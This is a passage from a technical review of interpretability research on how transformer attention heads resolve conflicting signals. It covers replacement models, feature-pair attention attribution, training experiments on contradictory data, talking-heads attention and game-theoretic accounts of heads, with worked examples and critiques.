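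The missing 11 percent could matter for conflicts, which are rare in ordinary text. A replacement can have a low average error and still omit something the model uses only when a prompt contradicts a well-known fact. Lorsa's errors also resemble those of sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned directions, so both methods may miss the same parts of what a layer does.

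#### What it finds

Many of the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M are narrower versions of known attention heads. They include name movers, successor heads, induction heads for particular words, and a copy-suppression head. Copy suppression therefore appears as a separate function even when the method doesn't start from the original heads.

One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you". Its output comes almost equally from two original heads, L5H0 and L5H7. In a separate path-patching test of induction, L5H0 contributed 4.00 and L5H7 only 0.62. A researcher who ranked heads by their overall effect might ignore L5H7, even though it supplies about half of the induction for "you".

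In Llama-3.1-8B, several Lorsa heads are jointly involved in arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the final position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions, so the heads identify the number only in combination.

He and colleagues measured how often a function is spread over several heads by counting how many original heads account for 90 percent of each Lorsa head's output in Pythia-160M. About half of the Lorsa heads came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. In the main text, they write that only about 25 percent are spread over several heads, which doesn't match this breakdown from their appendix. The count depends on the cut-off, since a Lorsa head that gets 88 percent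 of its output from one original head would count as coming from two.

Lorsa heads aren't fully separate units either. Each group of 64 or 128 shares one QK circuit, and most of the heads are never active. Because each replacement covers one layer, the method can't detect a function that extends over several layers. He et al. traced an induction circuit in a two-layer model, but their early attempts in larger models failed to find Lorsa heads that use one another's outputs in their queries or keys. The method therefore hasn't yet provided evidence about interactions between Lorsa heads when signals conflict.

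### Why a head attends to a position

Neither of these methods explains why a head attends where it does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. They first use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning, such as "yellow" or "banana". If feature $f$ has strength $\alpha_f$ and direction $d_f$ at the query position, and feature $g$ has strength $\beta_g$ and direction $d_g$ at the key position, the score before scaling is

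$$\sum_f \sum_g \alpha_f\,\beta_g\; d_f\,W_{QK}\,d_g^{\top} + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each link between a feature in one layer and a feature in the next.

#### Checking whether a banana is yellow

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to recall the colour of a banana and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did.

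Two groups of heads compare the colour with the object directly, from the position of the colour. In *concordance heads*, pairing "yellow" with "banana" raises the attention score for "banana", while pairing "red" with "banana" lowers it. *Discordance heads* do the reverse. The group that attends to "banana" determines whether the heads write a signal for a plausible property or for a discordant statement, and later components turn that signal into "Yes" or "No".

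To test this, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of these heads while the model processed the yellow prompt. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling up the output of just one such head reversed the answer. The same heads seemed to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

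The discordance heads are the strongest evidence so far that some heads in a trained model detect disagreement between a statement and what the model has learned. They appear to compare signals at two positions, as the attention equations allow. They respond differently to true and false statements, affect the model's answer, and work on at least two topics.

Asking whether a statement is true still doesn't test arbitration, because the model only has to report the disagreement, not choose which source to follow. A better test would state falsely that a banana is red, then ask what colour it is. If the discordance heads became active, and changing their output altered whether the model answered "red" or "yellow", they would be part of how the model settles the conflict. Kamath and colleagues didn't run this experiment.

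#### Limits of the method

The method explains the scores before the softmax, but not how the softmax makes positions compete. A head may attend to "banana" because its score there is high or because its scores elsewhere are low, and researchers have to look for the second cause by hand. The autoencoders' reconstruction errors can also hide where a feature came from. Kamath and colleagues name each head for what it does on the prompt being studied, and they caution that it may do other things on other prompts.

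### Opposing heads and opposing features

Signals can conflict within a single head. Suppose one pair of features raises a head's score for "basketball" by 3 and another lowers it by 2. The attention weight reflects only the net increase of 1, so the head looks the same as one where a single pair raises the score by 1. Kamath and colleagues found that several pairs can contribute to the same score. When Haiku completes a second mention of "Aunt Mary" with "Sue", one pair matches "Mary" with the token that followed it earlier, and another independently matches names of aunts and uncles. Both pairs favour "Sue" here, but in another prompt they could favour different names.

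A head with several functions could also support the prompt in some cases and memory in others, without any change in its weights. The heads that switch in this way may have several functions, with the wording of the prompt determining which one is active.

A function on one side of a conflict can also be spread over so many heads that no single head represents it. In a similar prompt about "Aunt Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to edit between 3 and 10 percent of Haiku's heads to stop the model from repeating the name. They needed fewer than half as many when they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, which suggests that self-repair is part of the reason so many edits were needed. Any table of interactions between whole heads, including one based on game theory, would count such a function many times.

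This limits what we can conclude from a negative contribution, as head C shows, but it doesn't invalidate the ablation results, because removing a head has the same measured effect whatever functions it contains. The claim that L10H7 opposes the name movers is better supported than most, because copy suppression accounts for most of the head's direct effect on ordinary text. For other heads, researchers could remove one feature at a time from a head's output and check which ones produce the opposition. If the head still lowers the logit of "basketball" after they remove everything unrelated to the two sports, and does so only when another component supports that word, there is a good case for calling it an opponent.

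## Training experiments on contradictory data and connected heads

Two models can learn different rules for handling contradictions and still give the same answers on any data that resembles their training data. Researchers who train their own small models can detect this, because they control which cues the data contains. They can also track how a head develops during training, or change the architecture so that heads in the same layer share information.

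### Two rules that always agree

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) trained models on artificial-language documents in which one fact changes. Translated into English, a document might state three times that a box is red, later state once that it is blue, and then ask for the box's colour. The correct answer is always the latest value. Every document assigns values afresh, so the model can't memorise the answers, and the conflict is between two parts of the context.

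The old value always appears several times and the new value only once. A model can therefore find the answer by taking either the latest value or the rarest one, since in every training document

$$\arg\max_{v}\ \text{position}(v) \;=\; \arg\min_{v}\ \text{count}(v).$$

Training changes a model only through its loss, and both rules produce the same loss on every document. Accuracy on these documents can't show which rule a model has learned.

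To separate the rules, Liao and Liang edited new documents. They kept the first "red" and changed the other two to "blue", so that "red" now appears once and "blue" three times. The last statement still says "blue", so the correct answer, its position and the length of the document stay the same. But the rarest value is now "red". They then measured how the edit changed the model's preference:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{red})}{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{blue})} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{original}}(\text{red})}{p_{\text{original}}(\text{blue})}.$$

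Suppose the edit raises the probability of "red" from 0.01 to 0.05 and lowers that of "blue" from 0.98 to 0.94. The model still answers "blue", but $\Delta$ is +1.65, so repetition has weakened its preference for "blue" over "red". A negative $\Delta$ would mean that repetition strengthens the preference for a value, as it would if heads added up support from every copy. A model that relied only on recency would show little change.

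The models had 26 million parameters and 8 layers with 8 heads each. Liao and Liang varied the number of copies of the old value and the number of statements between the update and the question. They trained three models with different random seeds for each of 25 combinations, and all 75 models answered at least 99.9 percent of questions correctly. The table shows averages for each number of copies. The last column gives the range of the seeds' averages, which covers only two seeds for 12 and 16 copies.

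| Copies of the old value | Documents with a positive $\Delta$ | Training steps before the model learned to look up facts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 4,220–6,100 |
| 5 | 77% | 1,740–2,660 |
| 8 | 86% | 740–1,180 |
| 12 | 96% | about 400 |
| 16 | 88% | about 400 |

The percentage of documents with positive $\Delta$ often differed between models trained with different seeds. In one combination with three copies, it was 10 percent for the first model, 48 percent for the second and 98 percent for the third. Someone who trained only the first model would conclude that repetition supports a value, while the third would lead them to the opposite conclusion. The percentage differed between seeds by more than 30 points in 13 of the 25 combinations, while the sampling error was about 2.5 points.

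A single model can change its rule without any change in its accuracy. One model had answered every question correctly since step 5,000, but its share of positive results rose from 34 percent at step 10,000 to 86 percent at step 12,000.

Measurements from early in training can be even more misleading. Before learning to look up facts, some models copied whatever value stood at a fixed distance from the end. If the update comes one, two or three statements before the question, this shortcut gives the right answer a third of the time. In 32 of the 75 models, the last measurement before they learned to look up facts was positive in fewer than 20 percent of documents. These models had no mechanism yet for finding the values of a particular fact, so their results only resembled a preference for repeated values.

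Liao and Liang conclude that the data determines when a mechanism appears but not which one. This seems slightly too strong, because on average, more copies generally made models more likely to count repetition against a value. The number of copies affected how likely this was but did not determine whether a particular model would do it.

The experiment didn't examine attention heads, so it doesn't show whether different heads produced the different rules. It also used two cues that never disagreed in training, whereas cues in natural text sometimes do. Still, most accounts of how heads behave in conflicts are based on one trained copy of each model, and another copy could resolve the same conflicts differently. To show that a model follows a particular rule, researchers need cases where the plausible rules give different answers.

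### Suppression develops after copying

Suppression of a repeated name develops more predictably. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, followed it through the training of three Pythia models, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. Early in training, all three models ranked "John", the wrong answer, above "Mary". The 160-million-parameter model reached its lowest point at step 2,000 of 143,000, when it ranked "Mary" higher in only 32 percent of sentences. Its predictions of ordinary text kept improving during this period. The same dip occurred in nine other training runs of that model with different seeds, data orders or starting weights.

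Part of the cause was a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin selected these heads on one set of prompts and tested them on another. When they replaced the heads' outputs at the final word with their average outputs on sentences without a repeated name, the lead of "Mary" rose by 0.80 logits in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. They then replaced only what the heads read at the first "John" with values from a sentence that had another name there. The heads' contribution shifted to the new name, so these heads copy the name's identity.

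To find the head that later opposes this copying, Dahiya and Blondin chose the head in each fully trained model whose replacement most reduced the lead of "Mary". They then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints. The chosen heads were L8H9 in the 160M model, L12H12 in the 410M model and L11H0 in the 1B model. After training, these heads attend to the second "John" and directly lower that name's logit.

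At the low point, the heads were barely active. L8H9's attention to the second "John" rose from less than 1 percent at step 2,000 to 85 percent at step 3,000, as the model began to recover. This method selects heads that are strong at the end, so some growth is unavoidable. Another head could also have done some suppressing earlier.

A further experiment avoids that problem. Dahiya and Blondin put the fully trained head's weights into the early model and left everything else unchanged.

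| Model | Attention to the second "John", early | Attention after training | Lead of "Mary", early | Lead with the trained head's weights | Share of the later improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.9% | 93.4% | −0.75 | +0.85 | 35.3% |
| 410M | 6.2% | 33.6% | −0.70 | +1.88 | 67.9% |
| 1B | 1.4% | 52.7% | −0.54 | +0.98 | 40.5% |

Transplanting the weights of a single head was enough to reverse the average preference in all three models. The transplanted head used the early model's own activations, so at least some of the information it needs was there before the model learned to use it. Other components also matter, since the fully trained models still preferred the correct name in 78, 90 and 99 percent of sentences, from the smallest model to the largest, when the researchers replaced the head's output.

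These results don't establish that the suppressing head uses the copying heads' output. It attends to the second "John", so it might lower that name's logit because the name is repeated, whether or not any head has copied it. That would be summation rather than conditional suppression. Removing the copying heads from a fully trained model would show whether the suppression depends on them.

Copying appears before suppression, which fits McDougall and colleagues' suggestion that L10H7 may have developed to cancel early copying. But Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data.

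The same order appeared in two separately trained GPT-2 models, where the head that later suppressed the repeated name had almost no effect at step 1,500. This head was different in each model, so the same function can recur across training runs in different heads.

### Heads that count separately

Heads can also look opposed when they are all solving the same problem. Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025), in *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, gave a small model strings of the digits 0, 1 and 2. The model had to output one token if the string had more 1s than 0s and another if it didn't, then end the sequence. It had a single layer with 16 heads and no MLP, so no head could use another's result.

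The researchers first trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from each head's output. The classifier was more than 98 percent accurate for about half of the heads and close to guessing for about 40 percent. The researchers then kept only one head at a time and let the model's own output layer produce the answer. All but one of the heads did no better than guessing in this test. The model needed nearly all its heads to answer reliably.

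The tests give different results because most heads consistently favour one answer. Suppose that head A adds 6 to the lead of "more 1s" when that answer is right and 4 when it is wrong, while head B adds −4 and −6 in the same two cases. By itself, A always answers "more 1s" and B never does. Together they add 2 when "more 1s" is right and −2 when it is wrong. Direct logit attribution would show the two heads always pushing in opposite directions, although both respond to the evidence in the same way, each contributing 2 more when "more 1s" is right.

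Zsámboki and colleagues describe the heads as a pseudo-ensemble, in which every head works on the same task instead of a part of it. They attribute the constant biases to the need to end the sequence, which requires the output layer to combine the heads unevenly. The pseudo-ensemble description doesn't fit the 40 percent of heads whose outputs are nearly useless for counting. The classifier also has the usual weakness of a probe, because the model never relies on a single good head.

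The successful heads show how a head can weigh opposing evidence without interacting with other heads. Each attends about equally to 0s and 1s, and more than ten times as much to either as to 2s. Its output is therefore an average that lies closer to the value for whichever of 0 or 1 is more common. The layer adds up many such averages.

Training heads together didn't improve them either. In tests with two-dimensional embeddings, 1.7 percent of heads trained alone separated the two kinds of string perfectly, compared with 0.2 percent of heads trained in groups of 64.

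### A task that one head can't do

Some tasks require more than one head. *Two (Narrow) Heads Are Better Than (An Arbitrarily Wide) One* (Tesfaye, Kujawa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the endpoint selection problem. The input is two items followed by a selector and a fixed final token, such as "Paris, Rome, 2, #", and the model must output the item in the selected position, here "Rome". This resembles a conflict between two sources where the prompt specifies which one to follow.

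Tesfaye and colleagues prove that a model with one layer, one head and no MLP can't solve this task if both "Paris, Rome" and "Rome, Paris" can occur. More generally, it fails whenever the permitted pairs form a cycle. At the final token, the head computes a weighted sum and divides it by the softmax total. That total is positive, so it can't change which city leads. Before the division, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the contributions of selectors 1 and 2 to the lead of "Paris" over "Rome". Let $p$ be the contribution of everything else when "Paris" comes first, and $q$ the same when "Rome" comes first. The model needs

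$$s_1 + p > 0, \qquad s_2 + p < 0, \qquad s_1 + q < 0, \qquad s_2 + q > 0.$$

The first two conditions imply that $s_1$ is larger than $s_2$, and the last two imply the opposite. So the four conditions can't all hold, no matter how wide the head is or how precise its numbers are.

Two heads can do the task because each has its own softmax. In one solution, the first head mostly attends to the first item and the second head to the second item. A selector of 2 gets an extremely low score in the second head, which leaves more weight there for the other tokens. The two heads' combined weights are then 0.69 for the first item and 0.75 for the second, so the second item wins. A selector of 1 has the same effect in the first head.

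Neither head reads the other's output, so a task can require two heads without requiring a connection between them. Training also produced such solutions. When every ordered pair of items could occur, two-head models reached 100 percent accuracy, while one-head models reached about 65 to 72 percent. According to the proof, one head can achieve at most 75 percent in this case.

The impossibility result depends on the final token being fixed. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) notes that it no longer holds if the model answers at the selector's position. The selector then supplies the query and can direct the head to either item. In an ordinary transformer, an earlier layer can also carry the selector to the final position, so the theorem doesn't limit full language models.

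#### Detecting a difference

Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, extend this argument to any number of heads. They prove that $k$ heads in one layer can compute parity (whether an odd number of bits are 1) for $k$ bits but not for $k+1$. The parity of two bits is odd exactly when they differ, so a single head of this kind can't compute whether two tokens disagree, but two heads can.

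*Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* describes a simple solution by Viswanathan. One head detects whether both bits are 1 (AND), and the other detects whether at least one is (OR). Subtracting the results gives

$$\text{OR}(x_1, x_2) - \text{AND}(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \ne x_2,\\ 0 & \text{if } x_1 = x_2.\end{cases}$$

In a deeper model, a single head could detect a difference if earlier layers had put one of the two items into its query. In these proofs the query is always the same, so the head has nothing to compare a token with.

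For arbitration, this means a layer can represent a disagreement even if none of its heads does so alone. A search that examines heads one at a time could miss such a signal. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, not that language models learn them, and more complicated rules can require far more heads. Rajaraman and colleagues show that $2^n$ heads are enough for any yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, and that the number needed for almost all such functions grows at least as fast as $2^n/n^2$.

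### Connecting heads within a layer

Standard heads in one layer can't use one another's results, but researchers have tried connecting them. Shazeer, Lan and colleagues (2020), in *Talking-Heads Attention*, added two mixing steps, one just before the softmax and one just after it. If head $g$ gives position $j$ the score $s^g_{ij}$, the layer computes

$$\tilde s^{\,h}_{ij} = \sum_g s^g_{ij}\,L_{gh}, \qquad a^h_{ij} = \frac{e^{\tilde s^{\,h}_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{\tilde s^{\,h}_{im}}}, \qquad \tilde a^{\,h}_{ij} = \sum_g a^g_{ij}\,P_{gh}.$$

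Head $h$ then averages its values with the mixed weights $\tilde a^{\,h}_{ij}$. The model learns the matrices $L$ and $P$ in training and uses them unchanged for every prompt. With 12 heads, they add only 288 parameters to each attention layer.

Suppose head 1 gives "basketball" a score of 2 and "Messi" a score of 0, while head 2 gives them 0 and 1. If the first mixing step subtracts head 2's scores from head 1's, head 1's scores become 2 and −1. Its weight on "basketball" rises from 0.88 to 0.95 because head 2 gave "Messi" the higher score.

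#### Whether the heads really exchange anything

This looks like communication, but a head without any connections could produce the same scores. Leaving out the usual scaling, the mixed score is

$$\tilde s^{\,h}_{ij} = x_i\Big(\sum_g L_{gh}\,W_Q^g W_K^{g\top}\Big)x_j^{\top},$$

which is the score of one head with a larger QK circuit. The second step can be rewritten in the same way, with a larger OV circuit for each attention pattern. Shazeer and colleagues themselves point out that standard and talking-heads attention are both special cases of a layer whose heads have unrestricted QK and OV circuits. Talking-heads attention gives each head access to larger circuits at little cost, because the heads share the matrices from which it builds them.

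Their results fit this interpretation. They trained a T5 model, with 12 layers for reading text and 12 for producing it, to fill gaps in web pages. The table gives the average loss on new text, where lower is better.

| Attention layer | Heads | Width of each head | Parameters per attention layer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12 | 64 | 2.4 million | 1.678 |
| Talking heads | 12 | 64 | 2.4 million | 1.641 |
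| Standard | 24 | 32 | 2.4 million | 1.669 |
| Talking heads | 24 | 32 | 2.4 million | 1.624 |
| Standard, wider heads | 24 | 64 | 4.7 million | 1.625 |
| Unrestricted circuits, no mixing | 12 | 768 | 14.2 million | 1.586 |

With 24 heads, mixing lowered the loss by 0.045, but doubling the width of the unconnected heads lowered it by almost as much. Unconnected heads with unrestricted circuits did best, though they used six times as many parameters as the standard layer. The gain from mixing therefore shows that sharing matrices is efficient, but not that heads benefit from responding to one another.

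Both mixing steps contributed. With 24 heads, mixing only the scores gave a loss of 1.652, and mixing only the weights gave 1.636. The benefit also grew as heads became narrower. When Shazeer and colleagues went from 24 heads to 48 narrower ones, standard attention got worse, while talking-heads attention improved to 1.603. This would be expected if mixing makes up for heads that are too narrow to match queries and keys well. With 24 heads, mixing increased the time per training step from 0.17 to about 0.22 seconds.

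Shazeer and colleagues found similar benefits in BERT and ALBERT. In BERT with 12 heads, mixing raised the score on a question-answering test from 88.5 to 89.2. BERT's learned mixing matrices also had large entries linking different heads, which the researchers took as a sign of considerable exchange between heads. But the design doesn't pair a particular attention pattern with a particular set of values, so large entries away from the diagonal are expected, as the researchers acknowledge. These entries don't show that one head's result influences another's.

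Mixing the heads' queries, keys or values with fixed weights would add even less. In a standard layer, each of these is a linear function of the same input, so an ordinary head of the same width could learn the mixture directly. This might make training easier, but it wouldn't let heads exchange results while the model runs.

Shazeer and colleagues also tried a variant that can't be rewritten so easily, in which the mixing depends on the tokens. One head's scores can then be added to another's in some contexts and subtracted from them in others. With 12 heads, this lowered the loss from 1.641 to 1.595 but didn't improve results on language tasks. Even in this variant, the mixing depends on the layer's input and not on the other heads' outputs.

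#### What the gains mean for conflicts

None of these experiments tested how a model chooses between contradictory sources. The closest test was MNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, but does not have to choose which sentence to rely on. Talking-heads attention raised T5's accuracy on MNLI from 86.4 to 87.4 percent with 24 heads, but left it at 86.2 percent with 12 heads.

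The gains also don't imply that standard models fail to resolve conflicts. Standard heads can already use results from earlier layers, and separate heads in one layer can solve the endpoint selection problem. A direct comparison would train standard and connected models on documents like those of Liao and Liang, but with recency and rarity sometimes favouring different values. If only the connected model learned to follow the correct cue in new combinations, and removing the connections eliminated that ability, the connections would be helping it to resolve the conflict. The comparison would also need unconnected heads with equally large circuits, since extra width could produce the same improvement.

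## Claims that a model contains debating agents

Some researchers describe a language model as a group of agents that compete, cooperate or debate. Some use "agents" to mean attention heads, and others use it to mean different voices in the text a model writes while working on a problem. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Attention heads as players in a game

The best argument for treating heads as agents is based on how they are trained. If one head already copies names well, a second head that also copies them adds little, so what is useful for one head to learn depends on what the others have learned. Game theory covers situations like this and can be used to work out whether the outcome is worse than it needs to be.

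Chakrabarti and Balachundar (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention is a Multi-Player Game*, make the comparison exact. The players are heads, and a player's action is its set of parameters, $\theta_i$. Each head has a private cost,

$$C_i = \pi_i\,\mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the whole model's average loss, $\pi_i$ is the head's share of responsibility for it, and the last term penalises large weights. The shares add up to 1.

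In a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its own cost by changing only its own action. Chakrabarti and Balachundar prove that the heads' game is a potential game, which means that a single function reflects every player's incentives. Here it is

$$\Phi = \mathcal{L} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i \frac{1}{\pi_i}\lVert\theta_i\rVert^2.$$

The slope of $C_i$ with respect to head $i$'s parameters is always $\pi_i$ times the slope of $\Phi$. So when training reaches a flat point of $\Phi$, no head $i$ can lower $C_i$ by changing its parameters very slightly. This is weaker than a full Nash equilibrium, since a larger change might still lower $C_i$.

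An equilibrium can also be wasteful. Chakrabarti and Balachundar define a social cost as the loss plus one term for information that heads duplicate and another for the total information they take from the input. The *price of anarchy* is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. If the worst equilibrium has a social cost of 3 and the lowest possible is 2, the price of anarchy is 1.5.

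To estimate how far heads interfere with one another, they use an interaction matrix $G$ with the entries

$$G_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}.$$

The first factor, $\omega_{ij}$, is the cosine similarity between the two heads' output matrices. The second, $\rho_{ij}$, is the cosine similarity between the training signals that reach the heads through those matrices. If the factors are 0.5 and 0.4, the entry is 0.2. The total interaction, $\Gamma(G)$, is the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, which is 0.28 for a layer with just these two heads. Their main theorem sets an upper limit on the price of anarchy, and this limit rises with $\Gamma(G)$. They argue that both redundancy and hallucination (fluent but false output) rise with the price of anarchy.

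### What the game leaves out

The proof of the potential game uses no property of attention. It works for any division of any model's parameters, because each player's objective is a share of one common loss plus a penalty on the player's own weights. For example, if we fit a straight line, $y = mx + c$, to some data, we can treat the slope and the intercept as players and assign each of them half of the error. The fitted line is then an equilibrium of their game. The slope and the intercept are not debating agents, so the proof does not show that a model contains any.

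The heads also have no opposing objectives. Suppose one head raises the logit of "basketball" and another raises that of "football". If the next word in the training text is "football", making that word more probable lowers the loss and both heads' costs. The cost of the head that promoted "basketball" does not fall when the model predicts "basketball" instead. For the same reason, it is hard to see why errors that two heads share should be missing from their private costs, as Chakrabarti and Balachundar claim. If shared errors make the model's predictions worse, they raise the loss, and every head's private cost includes part of that increase.

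A more technical problem is that the interaction matrix can change when the model's behaviour doesn't. A head's value and output matrices matter only through their product, so we can reorder the entries of its value vectors, and the rows of its output matrix to match, without changing its output. Suppose two heads have the same output matrix, whose rows are orthogonal and equal in length. Then $\omega_{ij}$ is 1. If we move every row of one head's matrix to a new position and reorder that head's values to match, the head works exactly as before, but $\omega_{ij}$ and $G_{ij}$ both become 0.

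In their theorem, Chakrabarti and Balachundar assume without proof that $G_{ij}$ limits how much changing one head alters the effect of changing another. In the example, that assumption would require the interaction to vanish when we reorder the rows. The theorem also applies to a modified game with an added redundancy penalty for each head, not to ordinary training.

Even a sound version of this theory would describe how the model got its weights. In the game, a head's action is its set of parameters. These stay fixed while the model processes a prompt about Messi, so no moves in the game occur during that time.

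### GAME-LoRA

Chakrabarti and Balachundar tested their theory with a fine-tuning method called GAME-LoRA. It freezes the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, and trains small additions to its attention layers on 20 million tokens of text. Two penalties act on the heads of layer 19. One pushes $G$ towards a matrix that represents no interactions, and the other reduces correlations between different features of the heads' outputs. They compared the result with a model fine-tuned the same way but without the penalties.

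| Benchmark | Without penalties | GAME-LoRA | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.458 | 0.491 | +7% |
| HaluEval, questions | 0.376 | 0.445 | +18% |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.438 | 0.500 | +14% |
| MemoTrap | 0.642 | 0.650 | +1% |
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | 0.252 | 0.263 | +4% |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | 0.401 | 0.412 | +3% |

The average improvement was about 8 percent, while scores on knowledge tests fell by 0.1 percent on average. More than four fifths of the improvement comes from HaluEval, which asks a model to judge whether a text contains a hallucination. Guessing would score about 0.5 on this test, so the model went from worse than guessing to no better than guessing. A change in how readily the model answers "yes" could produce such a gain. In a preliminary test on a model with 3 billion parameters, the score for questions rose from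 0.378 to 0.429, still below 0.5.

MemoTrap is closest to the conflicts between prompt and memory, because the model has to follow instructions to end a familiar phrase in an unusual way. GAME-LoRA raised the MemoTrap score by less than one percentage point, and the second penalty alone did as well.

The two penalties also allow a rough test of the theory. If interaction in the sense of $\Gamma(G)$ causes hallucinations, the penalty that acts directly on $G$ should help most. Used alone, that penalty improved the hallucination scores by 1.7 percent, while the penalty on the heads' outputs improved them by 5.1 percent.

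Chakrabarti and Balachundar call $\Gamma(G)$ a causal predictor of hallucination because a curve based on it fits the changes in hallucination during training, accounting for 53 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.53$). But the curve has three adjustable parameters, and it depends on $\Gamma(G)$, whereas the theorem uses $\Gamma(G)^2$. Many things also change together during training, so the fit can't separate the effect of $\Gamma(G)$ from other effects.

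The paper also reports that heads formed coalitions, with stronger interactions inside each group than between groups. It identifies the groups by clustering the final matrix, then shows that interactions within groups grew more over training than those between groups. But pairs of heads selected because their interactions ended high will usually show more growth than other pairs, even if all the changes were random. A fairer test would identify the groups in one training run and measure the growth in another run from the same starting weights.

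### Measuring interactions while the model answers

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, avoid one of these problems by treating the answer to a prompt as the game. They switch heads off in different combinations, by making their attention almost uniform, and record the log-odds of the correct answer, $v$. For two heads, the *Harsanyi dividend* is

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither}).$$

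The dividend of a combination of heads measures what the heads achieve together beyond the sum of what each achieves alone. Qu and colleagues grouped heads that share keys and values to keep the number of combinations manageable, which gave eight players in each layer. Most combinations had dividends near zero, a few had clearly positive ones, and some had negative ones. They interpret the negative dividends as implicit competition.

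This is better evidence that heads matter in combination than the training game is, but "competition" is a misleading name for a negative dividend. Suppose $v$ is 0 with neither head, 3 with only the first, −2 with only the second, and 1 with both. The dividend is $1 - 3 + 2 = 0$, so the measure finds no competition between two heads that directly oppose each other. Two heads that supply the same information might each give 2 alone but only 3 together. Their dividend is $3 - 2 - 2 = -1$, so the measure would label these redundant heads as competitors.

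The players in each game are also all heads in the same layer, so none receives another's output as input. Any nonzero dividend must therefore come from how later components, or the final conversion into probabilities, combine the heads' outputs.

### An arbiter added from outside

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *CoFact*, a method presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), also treat heads as collaborating agents. One part of the method is called a "conflict arbiter". For each head, it calculates the average cosine similarity between that head's attention pattern and those of the other heads in its layer. A second part measures how much the layer's output would change without the head. CoFact combines the two into a score,

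$$U_i = b \cdot \text{contribution}_i - c \cdot \text{similarity}_i,$$

where $b$ and $c$ are fixed numbers. It then puts the scores through a softmax and uses the results as the heads' weights when it adds up their outputs.

The arbiter penalises redundancy, so it can miss a contradiction. If one head gives "basketball" and "Messi" weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the similarity is 0.47, although the first may support "basketball" and the second "football". If both heads attend mainly to "basketball", with weights of 0.8 and 0.7, the similarity is 0.99, whether or not they write the same thing. GPT-2's name movers and the copy-suppression head L10H7 attend to the same name and push its logit in opposite directions, but the arbiter would treat them as near duplicates.

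CoFact raised the share of truthful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 49.4 to 67.8 percent, and the share of informative answers from 90.2 to 93.7 percent. Giving all heads equal weight, with no arbiter, raised the truthful share to 64.4 percent but lowered the informative share to 67.3 percent. The arbiter's scoring therefore seems to matter more for keeping answers informative than for making them true. Equal weights can change a model this much because they sum to 1, while an ordinary layer adds its heads' outputs at full strength.

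An unmodified model doesn't calculate any of these scores. Li, Wang and colleagues attribute hallucinations partly to the lack of a mechanism that adjusts each head's contribution during use. They show that an outside program can usefully reweight heads, which is a reason to build an arbiter but not evidence that the model already has one.

Chen, Yin and Toni (2025), in *Latent Debate*, propose an internal debate between arguments drawn from the residual stream rather than between heads. When a model judges whether a statement is true, they convert the residual stream at each of several tokens and layers into a preference for "True" or "False" and treat each preference as an argument. One argument "attacks" another if they favour different answers. A separate formula combines the arguments into a verdict, which matched Llama-13B's answer up to 97 percent of the time.

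Chen and colleagues say they mean "argument" metaphorically and present the formula as a simplified stand-in for the model. A close match is less surprising than it looks, since the later layers often already contain the model's answer. Disagreement in the middle layers helped to predict hallucinations, so the framework has a practical use. But the model's preference would also change from one layer to the next if components simply added their contributions in turn.

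### Debate in reasoning text

The strongest evidence for something like a debate comes from what models write. Reasoning models are trained to produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) collected these chains from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B on 8,262 problems in areas such as logic, mathematics and science. They compared these with responses from ordinary instruction-tuned models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, which share base models with the two reasoning models.

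Kim and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count four behaviours in each text: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After adjusting for the problem and the length of the text, they found that DeepSeek-R1 was 21 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to shift perspective and 19 points more likely to reconcile conflicting views. The corresponding differences between QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B were 38 and 34 points. Gemini's counts correlated reasonably well with a human rater's (0.63 to 0.86).

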